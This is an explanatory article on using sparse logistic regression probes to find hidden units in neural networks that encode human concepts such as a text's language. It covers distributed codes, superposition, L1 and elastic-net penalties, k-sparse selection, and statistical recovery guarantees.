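# Sparse logistic regression for linking hidden units to human concepts, and the problem of distributed representations

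## Hidden units, human concepts and two ways of encoding them

Sparse logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label from many candidate variables while giving most of them zero weight. Researchers use it to look for where a neural network encodes a human concept, such as whether a text is in French, a verb is in the past tense, or a review is positive. The network's hidden units are the candidate variables, and the concept is the label. Researchers often name the few units that keep a weight after the concept, for example "the French units". Whether that name is accurate depends on how the network encodes the concept, a question psychologists and neuroscientists were debating long before language models existed.

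### From a layer of activations to a probe

A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Each consists of units, and each unit outputs a single number, its activation, for a given input. A layer with *d* units therefore turns a passage of text into a list of *d* numbers, the vector *h* = (*h*₁, …, *h*_d). (A language model produces one such vector for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word; averaging over the tokens gives one vector for the passage.)

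A concept, in the sense that matters here, is a property of the input or output that people can recognise and label. Take "this text is French". A researcher collects passages, marks the French ones 1 and the others 0, runs them all through the network and records *h* for each. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these pairs, with the network itself left unchanged. If the classifier is a logistic regression, it computes

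P(French | *h*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*_d*h*_d)),

and training consists of finding the constant *b* and the weights *w*. A dense probe may put weight on every unit. A sparse probe has to make do with few, because a penalty or a fixed limit holds the other weights at zero. Suppose that a sparse probe on a layer of 4,096 units keeps three of them and still recognises French in nearly every new passage. It is tempting to conclude that those three units are where the network keeps French.

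### Local and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two ways a network of simple units can encode a set of things. A local representation uses one unit for each thing. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units for each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. The table shows four languages encoded locally by units 1 to 4 and in a distributed code by units A and B, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

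| Language of the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| German | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spanish | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 4 is on for French and off for everything else, so its activation alone is enough to identify French. Unit A is on for both French and Spanish, so distinguishing them requires the activation of unit B.

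Unit A is still useful to a probe. Suppose half the passages are French and the other three languages share the rest equally. The rule "French if unit A is on" is then wrong only on the Spanish passages, a sixth of the total, and scores 83 per cent. Unit B scores the same, with its errors on German. A probe limited to one unit would choose between them based on chance differences in the sample, and its score would not show that the code for French takes two units. If the dataset contains no Spanish, unit A alone scores 100 per cent.

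Hinton and colleagues gave several reasons why a network would use the less legible code, of which efficiency and generalisation matter most here. To show the gain in efficiency, they considered units that encode the position of a dot on a plane. Each unit covers a zone of the plane and switches on when the dot falls inside it. If the zones are small and do not overlap, only one unit is on at a time, and the accuracy of the code grows only with the square root of *n*, the number of units (in a space of *k* dimensions, with the *k*th root). If the zones are instead large overlapping circles of radius *r*, the pattern of active units changes every time the dot crosses the edge of a zone. The number of edges it crosses as it moves along a line, and so the accuracy of the code, is proportional to *n* × *r*. In *k* dimensions it is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1), so in a six-dimensional space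 doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit on its own becomes less specific. This works only when few dots are present at once, because when many crowd together, each zone contains several and the pattern no longer shows which.

Generalisation comes from overlap between patterns. In the chapter's example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections that lead out of the pattern for chimpanzees. If the pattern for gorillas shares many of the same units, the network's predictions about gorillas change too. In a local code, the chimpanzee and gorilla units have separate connections, so learning about one doesn't affect the other unless the designer adds a further process. Designers don't have to choose the patterns by hand. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* showed that a network trained on a set of propositions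 could find patterns that make their underlying features explicit.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Unit A responds to two related languages, but units in trained networks often respond to several unrelated concepts. Such units are called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that, in a random sample of 50 units from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the units typically became active in multiple unrelated contexts. Such findings are the main reason research has moved from single units towards directions and other structures in the whole space of activations, a shift described in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

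The best-known explanation is superposition: the network encodes more concepts than it has units, as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from a linear picture in which concept *i*, present to degree *x*ᵢ, adds *x*ᵢ times its own direction *W*ᵢ to the activation vector. The activation of a single unit *j* is then

*h*ⱼ = *x*₁*W*₁ⱼ + *x*₂*W*₂ⱼ + *x*₃*W*₃ⱼ + …,

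a sum over every concept whose direction has a component along that unit. In a local code each direction has one non-zero entry and the sum has one term. In a space of *n* dimensions only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore fit in many more concepts than units if it tolerates some interference, meaning that one concept, when present, looks like a faint trace of others. The price is low when each concept is rare, which is the condition about crowded dots again. The same work demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks.

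Polysemantic units, superposition and distributed codes often occur together, but they are distinct and affect sparse probes differently. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a network with 100 units, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Every unit is polysemantic and the network holds 200 features in superposition, yet exactly one unit represents each feature, so a sparse probe could find that unit. Conversely, a network may have no more concepts than units and represent every concept along a direction at an angle to the unit axes. This network has no superposition, but each concept is spread across many units, and any small set of units leaves most of it out.

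Olah (2023), in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, adds that people use "distributed" for two quite different strategies. In his example of coloured shapes, one network might have a unit for each colour and a unit for each shape, so that a red circle activates two units. Another might give each combination of colour and shape an arbitrary pattern over four units. Both networks spread the red circle over several units, but every unit in the first has a plain meaning. In the second, even a linear probe on all the units generally cannot pick out a colour.

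### When the unit axes are special

All of this assumes that the units are a sensible set of axes, and in some layers there is reason to think they are. Many layers end with an elementwise nonlinearity, a function applied to each unit separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. ReLU therefore treats the unit axes differently from any other axes, which can encourage the network to line concepts up with the unit axes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, and stress that it encourages alignment but does not guarantee it.

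Without such a function the argument fails. The standard example is the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The stream is a running sum to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. Layers read from and write to the stream by matrix multiplication, so multiplying the whole stream by any invertible matrix *R* and adjusting the neighbouring matrices to match gives a network that computes the same thing with the stream's coordinates mixed. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states this as a formal proposition for an idealised class of networks.

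In practice, the axes of the residual stream are not entirely arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters. If the axes were arbitrary, the values in an activation vector should roughly follow a bell curve. The model's values had far heavier tails, and this difference disappeared when the researchers rotated the stream at random. After ruling out other causes, they tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. A later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since a language model trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam showed no privileged axes.

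*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how much the axes mean. For each of a range of linguistic properties, the study found the single residual-stream coordinate that correlated best with the property in each of 12 language models, then checked the correlation on new data. It repeated this after random rotations. The original coordinates had higher correlations on average for every group of properties, by 0.018 (grammatical acceptability) to 0.054 (ratings of how strongly a word evokes the senses). But a rotation chosen to maximise the match beat the original coordinates in all 12 models and on every target, usually by a wide margin. So the axes carry some meaning, but most of the structure is not aligned with them.

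In feed-forward layers, where the nonlinearity acts, it makes a large difference where the units are measured. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Sets drawn from the activations just after the nonlinearity were about 100 times smaller than sets drawn from the layer's output, one matrix multiplication later. The measuring point matters more for sparse probes than for dense ones. If a layer is rotated, a dense probe without a penalty can rotate its weights to match and make exactly the same predictions, but a probe limited to three units cannot, so its result always depends partly on the axes.

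### Whether one unit can be read alone

On one view, a unit in a distributed code means nothing by itself. Roy's *A theory of the brain* (2012) quotes two statements of this view from 1995. The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe wrote that with distributed coding "individual units cannot be interpreted without knowing the state of other units". The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman wrote that a typical consequence is that "interpretable information cannot be obtained by examining activity of single hidden units".

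Roy quotes them to disagree about the brain. His argument uses a classic model of reading that has units for letter strokes, letters and words. The unit for the letter *t* is active for *time* and many other words, and each word activates several letter units, so the letter layer fits the definition of a distributed code even though the meaning of the *t* unit is clear. Roy's only test for a localist unit is whether it has a meaning that does not depend on other units' activity, and he thinks many brain cells pass. In one experiment he cites, epilepsy patients tried to bring up one of two superimposed pictures while a computer adjusted the display according to the firing of four of their neurons. They succeeded in 596 of 864 trials.

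Two years earlier, Plaut and McClelland's *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* had drawn a different conclusion from the same reading model. It argued that a code is local or distributed only relative to a set of entities. The model's letter layer, for example, is local for letters but distributed for words. Similarly, unit A in the table above is part of a distributed code for languages, but among these four it is on for exactly the Romance ones, so it is also a local unit for "Romance language". Unit B is on for German and French, a group with no obvious name. The paper's stronger objection is that nobody can establish that a cell responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. It discusses a study in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face out of 27, and that neuron might well have responded to other faces that the experimenters never showed.

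Much of this dispute is about definitions. Taken literally, Elman's statement is too strong even for the two-unit code, since either unit alone rules out two of the four languages. But Plaut and McClelland's point about testing applies fully to probes, because a probe for French uses only examples of French and whatever the researcher chose to compare them with. Showing that a unit separates those two sets does not establish what the unit means.

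### Prediction, location and use

Someone who reports three units for French may have any of three claims in mind.

The weakest claim is that the units predict the concept, meaning that their activations separate French from other text in passages not used in training. A probe tests this directly, at least for text similar to the dataset.

A stronger claim is that those units encode French itself and the rest of the layer does not. Accurate prediction is not enough to establish this. Olah points out that if a network has one unit for every combination of colour and shape, a linear probe can easily predict "red" by adding up the units for red circles, red squares and so on, although it seems wrong to say that the network has a feature for red. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, reaches a similar conclusion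 from the localist side. He requires only that a local unit respond most strongly to the thing it stands for, so it may also respond, more weakly, to similar things. A cell for his great-aunt would respond a good deal to a picture of his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks. Its response could therefore be used to distinguish the two pictures, even though the cell stands for neither person.

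The remaining claim is that the network uses the units when it processes French, for instance to choose a French word as the next word. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, includes such use in his definition of representation: a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He finds the evidence for single units weak on both counts. In one image classifier, researchers could link up to 37 units to "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units that matched a concept reduced performance on the related class by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case.

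A small loss is hard to interpret, however, because a distributed code would also produce one. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to map 20 written words to their meanings through 20 intermediate units, each involved in many words, until it was right 99.9 per cent of the time. With one intermediate unit removed, it failed in 140 of 10,000 tests. The errors were spread over several words, and no word was lost completely. The network had been using the missing unit, but the unit was not dedicated to any one word. An experimenter who switched it off and tested only one of the affected words could easily have concluded that it was the unit for that word.

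## How sparse logistic regression selects units

Sparse logistic regression selects units using a table of numbers, with a row for each passage, a column for each unit and one more column for the labels, such as whether the passage is in French. It uses no other information about the network, so the researcher's choices in building the table limit what can be concluded about the selected units.

### Building the table

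The researcher first decides where in the network to record activations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used feed-forward units just after the nonlinearity, where the axes are most likely to be meaningful. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for units that distinguish AI-written from human-written text. They recorded 768 numbers after each of the 12 layers of BERT, an older language model, which gave 9,216 numbers per text. They call these numbers neurons, but the numbers are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are only partly meaningful. *H-Neurons* (2025), a study of units linked to false answers, used each unit's contribution instead of its raw activation. The contribution is the size of what the unit adds to its layer's output, relative to the size of the whole output.

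For a property of the whole passage, such as its language, researchers usually average each unit's activations over the tokens. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* did this with proceedings of the European Parliament, starting each excerpt at a random point because the opening of a document might reveal the speaker's country. Averaging loses the variation within a passage, so a probe cannot distinguish a unit that responds strongly to French nouns from one that responds mildly to every French word if their averages are the same. For a property of a single token, such as the tense of a verb, the researcher has to choose which token's activations to use. The phrase "social security" is complete only at its second word, so the same study used the activations there. For people's occupations, it used those at the surname, because first names also indicate gender.

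The next step is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the L1 penalty, which grows with the size of each weight, would favour units with larger activations. A unit whose activations are a hundred times smaller than another's needs a weight a hundred times larger to have the same effect on the prediction. glmnet, a widely used package for fitting such models, standardises by default but converts the weights back to the original scale before returning them. Anyone ranking units by the size of their weights should therefore use the standardised scale.

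The researcher must then set aside some of the passages as a test set before selecting any units. Otherwise the test passages will influence the selection, and the final score will be too high. Accuracy can also be misleading when one class is much rarer than the other. If French is one of nine equally common languages in the data, a probe that always predicts "not French" is right 89 per cent of the time. Researchers usually correct for this by giving the rarer class more weight in training, so that the two classes count equally.

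### What the concept is compared with

A probe learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, so the negatives matter as much as the positives. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* illustrates this with the concept "politician". If the dataset contains only people's names, some of them politicians, a unit that responds to anything political will look like a politician unit. If the negatives are random words, hardly any of which name a person, a unit that responds to all people will look like a politician unit. Ruling out both errors requires negatives that include people who are not politicians and political text that does not name a politician. A unit that responds to famous people might still be mistaken for a politician unit, unless many of the non-politicians are famous too.

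The study applied the same idea to phrases. For each phrase, it used 2,000 excerpts ending in that phrase and two sets of 4,000 negatives, one in which the first word was followed by a different word and one in which the second word was preceded by a different word. For "social security", a unit that detects only one of the two words fails on one of these sets. For verb tense, all the negatives were verbs, so that a general verb unit would not be mistaken for a past-tense unit.

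Researchers sometimes have to create their own negative examples. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged each one by inserting words, deleting words or shuffling a few neighbouring ones. A language model judged about 94 per cent of a sample of the damaged sentences to be ungrammatical. A probe trained on such data might detect clumsy editing rather than grammar, so the researchers also tested it on collections of sentences that people had written and judged. Researchers can also match the positive and negative examples. Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, had a model answer the same question several times and compared its correct attempts with its incorrect ones, which removes differences in topic between the two groups.

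### The loss and its penalty

Let *h*ᵢⱼ be the activation of unit *j* on passage *i*, *y*ᵢ the label (1 for French, 0 otherwise) and *p*ᵢ the probability of French that the probe computes from its weights. Training a sparse probe means finding the constant *b* and the weights *w* that minimise

−(1/*N*) Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + *λ* Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|,

where *N* is the number of passages. The first part is the logistic loss. A French passage to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11 to the sum, and one to which it gives 0.1 contributes 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive. The second part is the L1 penalty, whose strength *λ* the researcher chooses. The constant *b* carries no penalty.

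To see why this penalty produces exact zeros, consider a unit whose weight is currently zero. Whether it should stay there depends on its average product with the prediction error,

*c*ⱼ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *h*ᵢⱼ (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ).

The error *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ is positive when the probe gives a French passage too low a probability and negative when it gives another passage too high a one. If the unit tends to be more active where the error is positive, *c*ⱼ is positive, and a positive weight would help. Moving the weight from zero to a small number *ε* reduces the logistic loss by about *ε* × *c*ⱼ and adds *λ* × *ε* to the penalty. The move pays only if *c*ⱼ is greater than *λ*. The same reasoning applies to negative weights, so at the best solution

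|*c*ⱼ| ≤ *λ* for every unit with zero weight, and |*c*ⱼ| = *λ* for every unit with a non-zero weight.

With an L2 penalty of (*λ*/2) Σⱼ *w*ⱼ², the gain is still about *ε* × *c*ⱼ, but the penalty rises by only (*λ*/2) × *ε*², which is less than the gain for a small enough *ε*. Any unit with even a little useful signal therefore gets some weight. At the solution, *w*ⱼ equals *c*ⱼ/*λ*, which is zero only if *c*ⱼ is exactly zero, and that almost never happens in real data.

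A unit can carry plenty of information about French and still get zero weight if the selected units already supply that information, because *c*ⱼ depends on the errors that remain after the other units have contributed. When two units carry nearly the same signal, the probe often keeps only one. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examined this weakness in a published set of selected units.

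### Soft-thresholding

Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007), in *Pathwise Coordinate Optimization*, work out the effect of the penalty for ordinary regression with one standardised variable. Let *z* be the weight the variable would get without a penalty. With the penalty, the problem is to minimise ½(*w* − *z*)² + *λ*|*w*|. For positive *w* the slope of this expression is *w* − *z* + *λ*, which reaches zero at *w* = *z* − *λ*. That is a valid answer only if *z* is greater than *λ*. For negative *w* the answer is *z* + *λ*, if *z* is below −*λ*. In between, the best weight is zero. In one formula,

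*S*(*z*, *λ*) = sign(*z*) × max(|*z*| − *λ*, 0).

This operation, called soft-thresholding, moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. An L2 penalty of strength *λ*₂ instead divides every weight by 1 + *λ*₂. The table shows the two operations, separately and combined, for three uncorrelated variables.

| Weight without a penalty | L1, threshold 0.2 | L2, strength 0.25 | Both |
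|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The L1 penalty removes the weakest variable, but it also cuts the middle variable's weight by two thirds, from 0.3 to 0.1. The surviving weights therefore underestimate each variable's contribution, and the penalty shrinks the smaller ones by a larger proportion.

Because activations are usually correlated, thresholding each weight once is not enough. Coordinate descent updates the weights one at a time. For each variable, it calculates what the others leave unexplained, finds the weight that best fits this remainder and soft-thresholds it. It cycles through all the variables until the weights stop changing. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) describes how to extend this method to logistic regression. Near the current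 weights, a weighted sum of squared errors approximates the logistic loss well. Passage *i* has weight *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) in this sum, where *p*ᵢ is the probe's predicted probability for that passage. This weight is 0.25 when *p*ᵢ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p*ᵢ is 0.99 or 0.01. The algorithm solves the approximate problem by coordinate descent, recomputes the approximation at the new weights and repeats.

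### From a strong penalty to a weak one

Nobody knows the right *λ* in advance, so the software fits the probe for a series of values, starting at the smallest *λ* for which every weight is zero. There the probe gives every passage the same probability, which is the share of French passages in the data. If that share is one half, *c*ⱼ is a quarter of the difference between the unit's mean activation on French passages and its mean on the others. The first unit to receive a weight is therefore the one with the largest difference in means, measured on the standardised scale. The selection of later units also depends on what the earlier ones have already explained.

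*ParaDeAl* (2026) still treats glmnet as the standard solver for such problems. By default, glmnet lowers *λ* in 100 steps, each a fixed percentage below the last. It starts each fit from the previous solution, which saves a lot of time because successive solutions are usually close. As the penalty weakens, more units enter the model, although a unit that entered early can drop out when correlated units enter.

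The series of penalties normally stops short of zero because, when a table has more units than passages, some combination of weights can usually separate the labels perfectly. Without a penalty, the weights would then grow without limit as the probabilities approached 0 and 1. The number of passages also limits how many units the L1 penalty can select, so a short list can result from a small dataset. Friedman and colleagues give a medical example with 72 samples and 3,571 genes, where the L1 penalty can select at most 72 genes however many are relevant, while the L2 penalty gives weight to all 3,571.

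The standard way to choose from the series is cross-validation. The researcher divides the training passages into, say, ten parts, fits the series on nine of them, measures the error on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. The researcher can then take the *λ* with the lowest average error, or the largest *λ* whose average error is within one standard error of the lowest. In an example from the glmnet guide with 20 variables, the first rule keeps nine variables and the second keeps eight. The second rule suits a researcher who wants a short list, since the accuracy it gives up is small and may be due to chance.

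Both rules are designed for good prediction, which does not guarantee a good list, and researchers who probe networks often use other criteria. Wang and colleagues adjusted *λ* until a chosen share of the weights, between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent, was non-zero. Blicharz and Grunwald wanted lists that stay the same when the data change. They tried several penalties and sample sizes and chose the combination whose lists overlapped most between fits, provided each list had at least 50 units. They then fitted the probe 15 times on different portions of the data. For text by GPT-4, an average fit kept 74 of the 9,216 coordinates. Across the 15 fits, 106 coordinates appeared at least once and 60 appeared in at least 12. The lists overlapped substantially, though any two fits shared at least three quarters of their training texts.

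These criteria can produce lists of quite different lengths from the same table, so the length of a list depends partly on which criterion the researcher chooses. It therefore doesn't measure how many units the network uses for the concept.

### The elastic net

The elastic net adds a squared term to the L1 penalty, so that the total penalty becomes

*λ* [*α* Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ| + ((1 − *α*)/2) Σⱼ *w*ⱼ²],

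with *α* between 0 and 1. At *α* = 1 it is the pure L1 penalty and at *α* = 0 the pure L2 penalty.

Suppose four identical units should together contribute a weight of 0.8. The L1 penalty is the same whether one unit has all 0.8 or each has 0.2, so with that penalty alone the division is arbitrary. The sum of squares is 0.64 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, so adding the squared term favours spreading the weight across the units. When units are similar but not identical, setting *α* to around 0.5 tends to keep or drop the whole group.

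That makes the elastic net a natural choice if a concept might be spread over a group of units. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) used it for this reason in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, since they expected some linguistic properties to depend on individual units and others on groups. They gave the two penalties separate strengths and tried a grid of values on the task of labelling English words by part of speech. The probe's accuracy was 94.0 per cent without any penalty, 93.4 per cent with both strengths at 0.00001, the setting they adopted, and about 83 per cent with an L1 strength of 0.001. They wanted to keep accuracy high, which required a light penalty. They then ranked the units by absolute weight and counted the top units as important, taking enough of them to make up a chosen share of the total weight. Because the penalty was so light, much of the selection depended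 on this cut-off.

### Choosing the best *k* units

A *k*-sparse probe limits the number of units more directly, by minimising the logistic loss with at most *k* non-zero weights. A given *k* sets the same limit for every concept and network, whereas the effect of a given penalty strength *λ* depends on the data.

Finding the best set of units is difficult because there are so many possible sets. A layer of 4,096 units contains about 11 billion sets of three and more than 10²⁹ sets of ten. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Scoring units one at a time does not solve it, because a unit's usefulness depends on which other units are selected. In the two-unit code for languages, units A and B each identified French with 83 per cent accuracy. If a copy of A is added, all three units have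 the same individual score, but A and its copy together still reach only 83 per cent, while A and B together reach 100.

The most common shortcut is to score each unit and take the top *k*. The simplest score is the difference between the unit's mean activation on positive and negative examples. The F-statistic compares that difference with the variation within each class. Mutual information measures how much the unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the label, so it can detect a unit that is moderately active for French text and either inactive or very active otherwise, which a difference in means may miss. Units can also be scored by their absolute weight in an L1 probe, which is the only one of these scores that takes the other units into account.

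*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* compared these methods on over 100 concepts and seven language models. The table gives the average F1 on test data, using the best layer for each concept and model. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most of the positive examples with few false positives.

| How the units were chosen | F1 with one unit | F1 with eight units | Running time in seconds |
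|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weight in an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Selecting units by their L1 weights works slightly worse than selecting them by difference in means when choosing one unit, and slightly better when choosing eight, as expected of a score that considers units together. But the differences are small, and eight random units reach 0.755, so a score of 0.85 from eight carefully chosen units would be much less impressive than it sounds.

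The same study also used adaptive thresholding, which trains an elastic-net probe on many units, keeps those with the largest absolute weights, trains a new probe on these alone, and repeats until one unit remains. Each round re-estimates the weights of the remaining units without the discarded ones. Because this produces a probe at each size, the researcher can see how quickly accuracy falls as *k* decreases. However, a discarded unit cannot return, even if it would have been part of the best small set.

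### Exact search by cutting planes

It is sometimes possible to find the best set of units, and prove it is the best, without trying every set. *Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017) describes a method for doing this that adds a squared L2 term to the loss.

1. Start with some set of *k* units, for instance one from an L1 probe.
2. Fit a probe on this set. Record its loss and a slope for every unit in the layer, which estimates how much the loss would change if that unit joined or left.
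3. Use the loss and the slopes to draw a plane. Because the problem is convex, the plane gives a value no higher than the true loss for any other set of units.
4. Find the set of at most *k* units for which the highest of all the planes so far is lowest. No set can have a loss below this value.
5. Fit a probe on the new set. If its loss is equal to the lower limit, the set is optimal. If not, draw another plane and continue.

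The slope in step 2 is proportional to the square of the unit's summed product with the prediction error. An L1 probe compares this same summed product with *λ*, so both methods use the same evidence about each unit. The L1 probe penalizes each unit by the size of its weight, while exact search limits the number of units.

In one set of tests with 1,000 variables, the method needed thousands of planes and reached a three-minute time limit when there were few examples, but with many examples it finished in seconds using fewer than twenty planes. It usually found the best set early and spent the remaining time proving that it was the best. *Sparse Regression* (2019) describes a version that stops once the gap between the loss and the lower limit is below a chosen tolerance. On data from 1,145 lung cancer patients, Bertsimas and colleagues distinguished two types of tumour using 50 of 14,858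 genes, while an L1 probe used 171. Their accuracy was almost the same (areas under the curve of 0.982 and 0.987, where 1 is perfect), so the L1 probe used more than three times as many genes as good prediction required.

The guarantee of optimality is limited in practice. To save time, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* ran its exact search only on the 50 units with the largest difference in means, with a one-minute limit that the search often reached for larger *k*. It also used the hinge loss of support vector machines instead of logistic loss. A set found to be optimal is therefore the best only among sets drawn from those 50 units, for that loss and L2 strength. The 50 may exclude units that are useful only in combination with others.

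### Refitting and reading the weights

After choosing the units, researchers usually fit a new probe to them alone, without the L1 penalty. Soft-thresholding makes the surviving weights too small, so the original sparse probe understates how well the units can predict the concept. Refitting also allows a fair comparison with other selection methods, such as ranking units by mean difference, which doesn't produce a probe. Wang and colleagues refitted with an L2 penalty and compared the result with the average for 30 random sets of the same size, to measure how much the selection improved on what almost any set of units would achieve.

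A related test keeps the dense probe unchanged and sets all but the top units to zero. Dalvi and colleagues tried both zeroing and retraining, and found that retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy. Zeroing shows how much the original probe depended on the other units, whereas refitting shows how well a new probe can predict without them. In the study by Blicharz and Grunwald, probes refitted on only 45 to 62 coordinates were right 86.5 to 97.2 per cent of the time, depending on which model had written the AI text, compared with 90.5 to 98.8 per cent for probes on all 9,216. The small sets were therefore nearly sufficient for prediction, but this result doesn't show how well the other coordinates could predict on their own.

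Higher activation of a unit raises the probe's predicted probability of French if the unit's weight is positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative. *H-Neurons* kept only units with positive weights, on the grounds that these predict false answers. Most rankings use the absolute value of the weight, so they mix units with positive and negative weights. A unit may have a negative weight because it responds to other languages, or because the probe uses it to cancel an unwanted part of another unit's signal. For example, if unit 1 responds to French and to legal text, and unit 2 responds only to legal text, a probe can subtract unit 2 from unit 1 to get a cleaner signal for French. Unit 2 then appears on the list of French units even though it does not respond to French.

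Dong and colleagues found probe weights too sensitive to which units the probe included, so they ranked units by the difference in means instead. This avoids cancellation but ignores all interactions between units. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) write in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* that L1 suits concepts that a few specialised units encode, while L2 suits concepts that a group encodes jointly. Choosing either penalty therefore means assuming how the units encode a concept before examining them.

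### When a unit is broader or narrower than the label

For a single unit, the pattern of errors is often more informative than the overall score. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of positive examples that the probe finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a test set has 300 French passages and 100 each in English, German and Spanish. A unit that is active on all the French and Spanish passages has a recall of 100 per cent for the label "French", but its precision is 75 per cent because only 300 of those 400 passages are French. High recall with lower precision is typical of a unit that is broader than the label. A unit that is narrower than the label, such as one that responds only to French legal text, might be active on 60 passages, all of them French, for a precision of 100 per cent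 and a recall of 20 per cent.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found both patterns in a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. One unit was active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles, as in "the house built last year". Another responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones. Neither unit matches a standard grammatical category. Low precision can also mean that a unit is polysemantic, and examining its false alarms can help show which explanation is right. If a unit tested for French has false alarms only on Spanish text, it may represent Romance languages. If the false alarms are a mixture of dates, recipes and football scores, a broader concept is unlikely to cover them.

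Precision also depends on how common each kind of negative is in the test set. With 200 Spanish passages instead of 100, the precision of the French-and-Spanish unit falls to 60 per cent, and with none it rises to 100, although the unit has not changed. Rare negatives are especially easy to miss. If one word in 10,000 belongs to a section heading, a random sample of 5,000 negatives will usually contain one such word or none. In the same study, one unit seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95 on the probing dataset. When the researchers counted all the places where it was active, less than half were titles and the rest were section headings.

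## What statistical theory says about the selected units

Statisticians have worked out when an L1 penalty selects the right variables rather than a set that only predicts well. Their theorems assume that the labels come from a logistic model in which only *s* of the *d* units have non-zero weights. These *s* units are called the true units, and recovery means that the probe selects exactly these units.

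The idea of true units is an idealisation for a neural network, because the text determines whether a passage is in French and the activations only reflect it. The nearest equivalent is the set of units that would have a nonzero weight in the best dense probe trained on unlimited data, which in a real layer could be every unit.

### How much data recovery takes

Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, proved a guarantee for binary variables, such as the votes of politicians. They predicted each variable from all the others to find out which ones depend directly on each other. If the correlations meet certain conditions, L1 logistic regression recovers the true variables with high probability once

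*N* > *L* × *s*³ × log *d*,

where *N* is the number of examples and *L* is a constant that does not depend on *N*, *s* or *d*. Because of the logarithm, extra candidates cost little. Searching 32 layers of 4,096 units instead of one raises the requirement by only 42 per cent, whereas doubling the number of true units multiplies it by eight. The theorem gives no value for *L*, so a researcher can't use it to calculate how many passages are enough. It also covers only true variables whose weights are large enough, with a minimum that shrinks in proportion to √(*s* log *d* / *N*).

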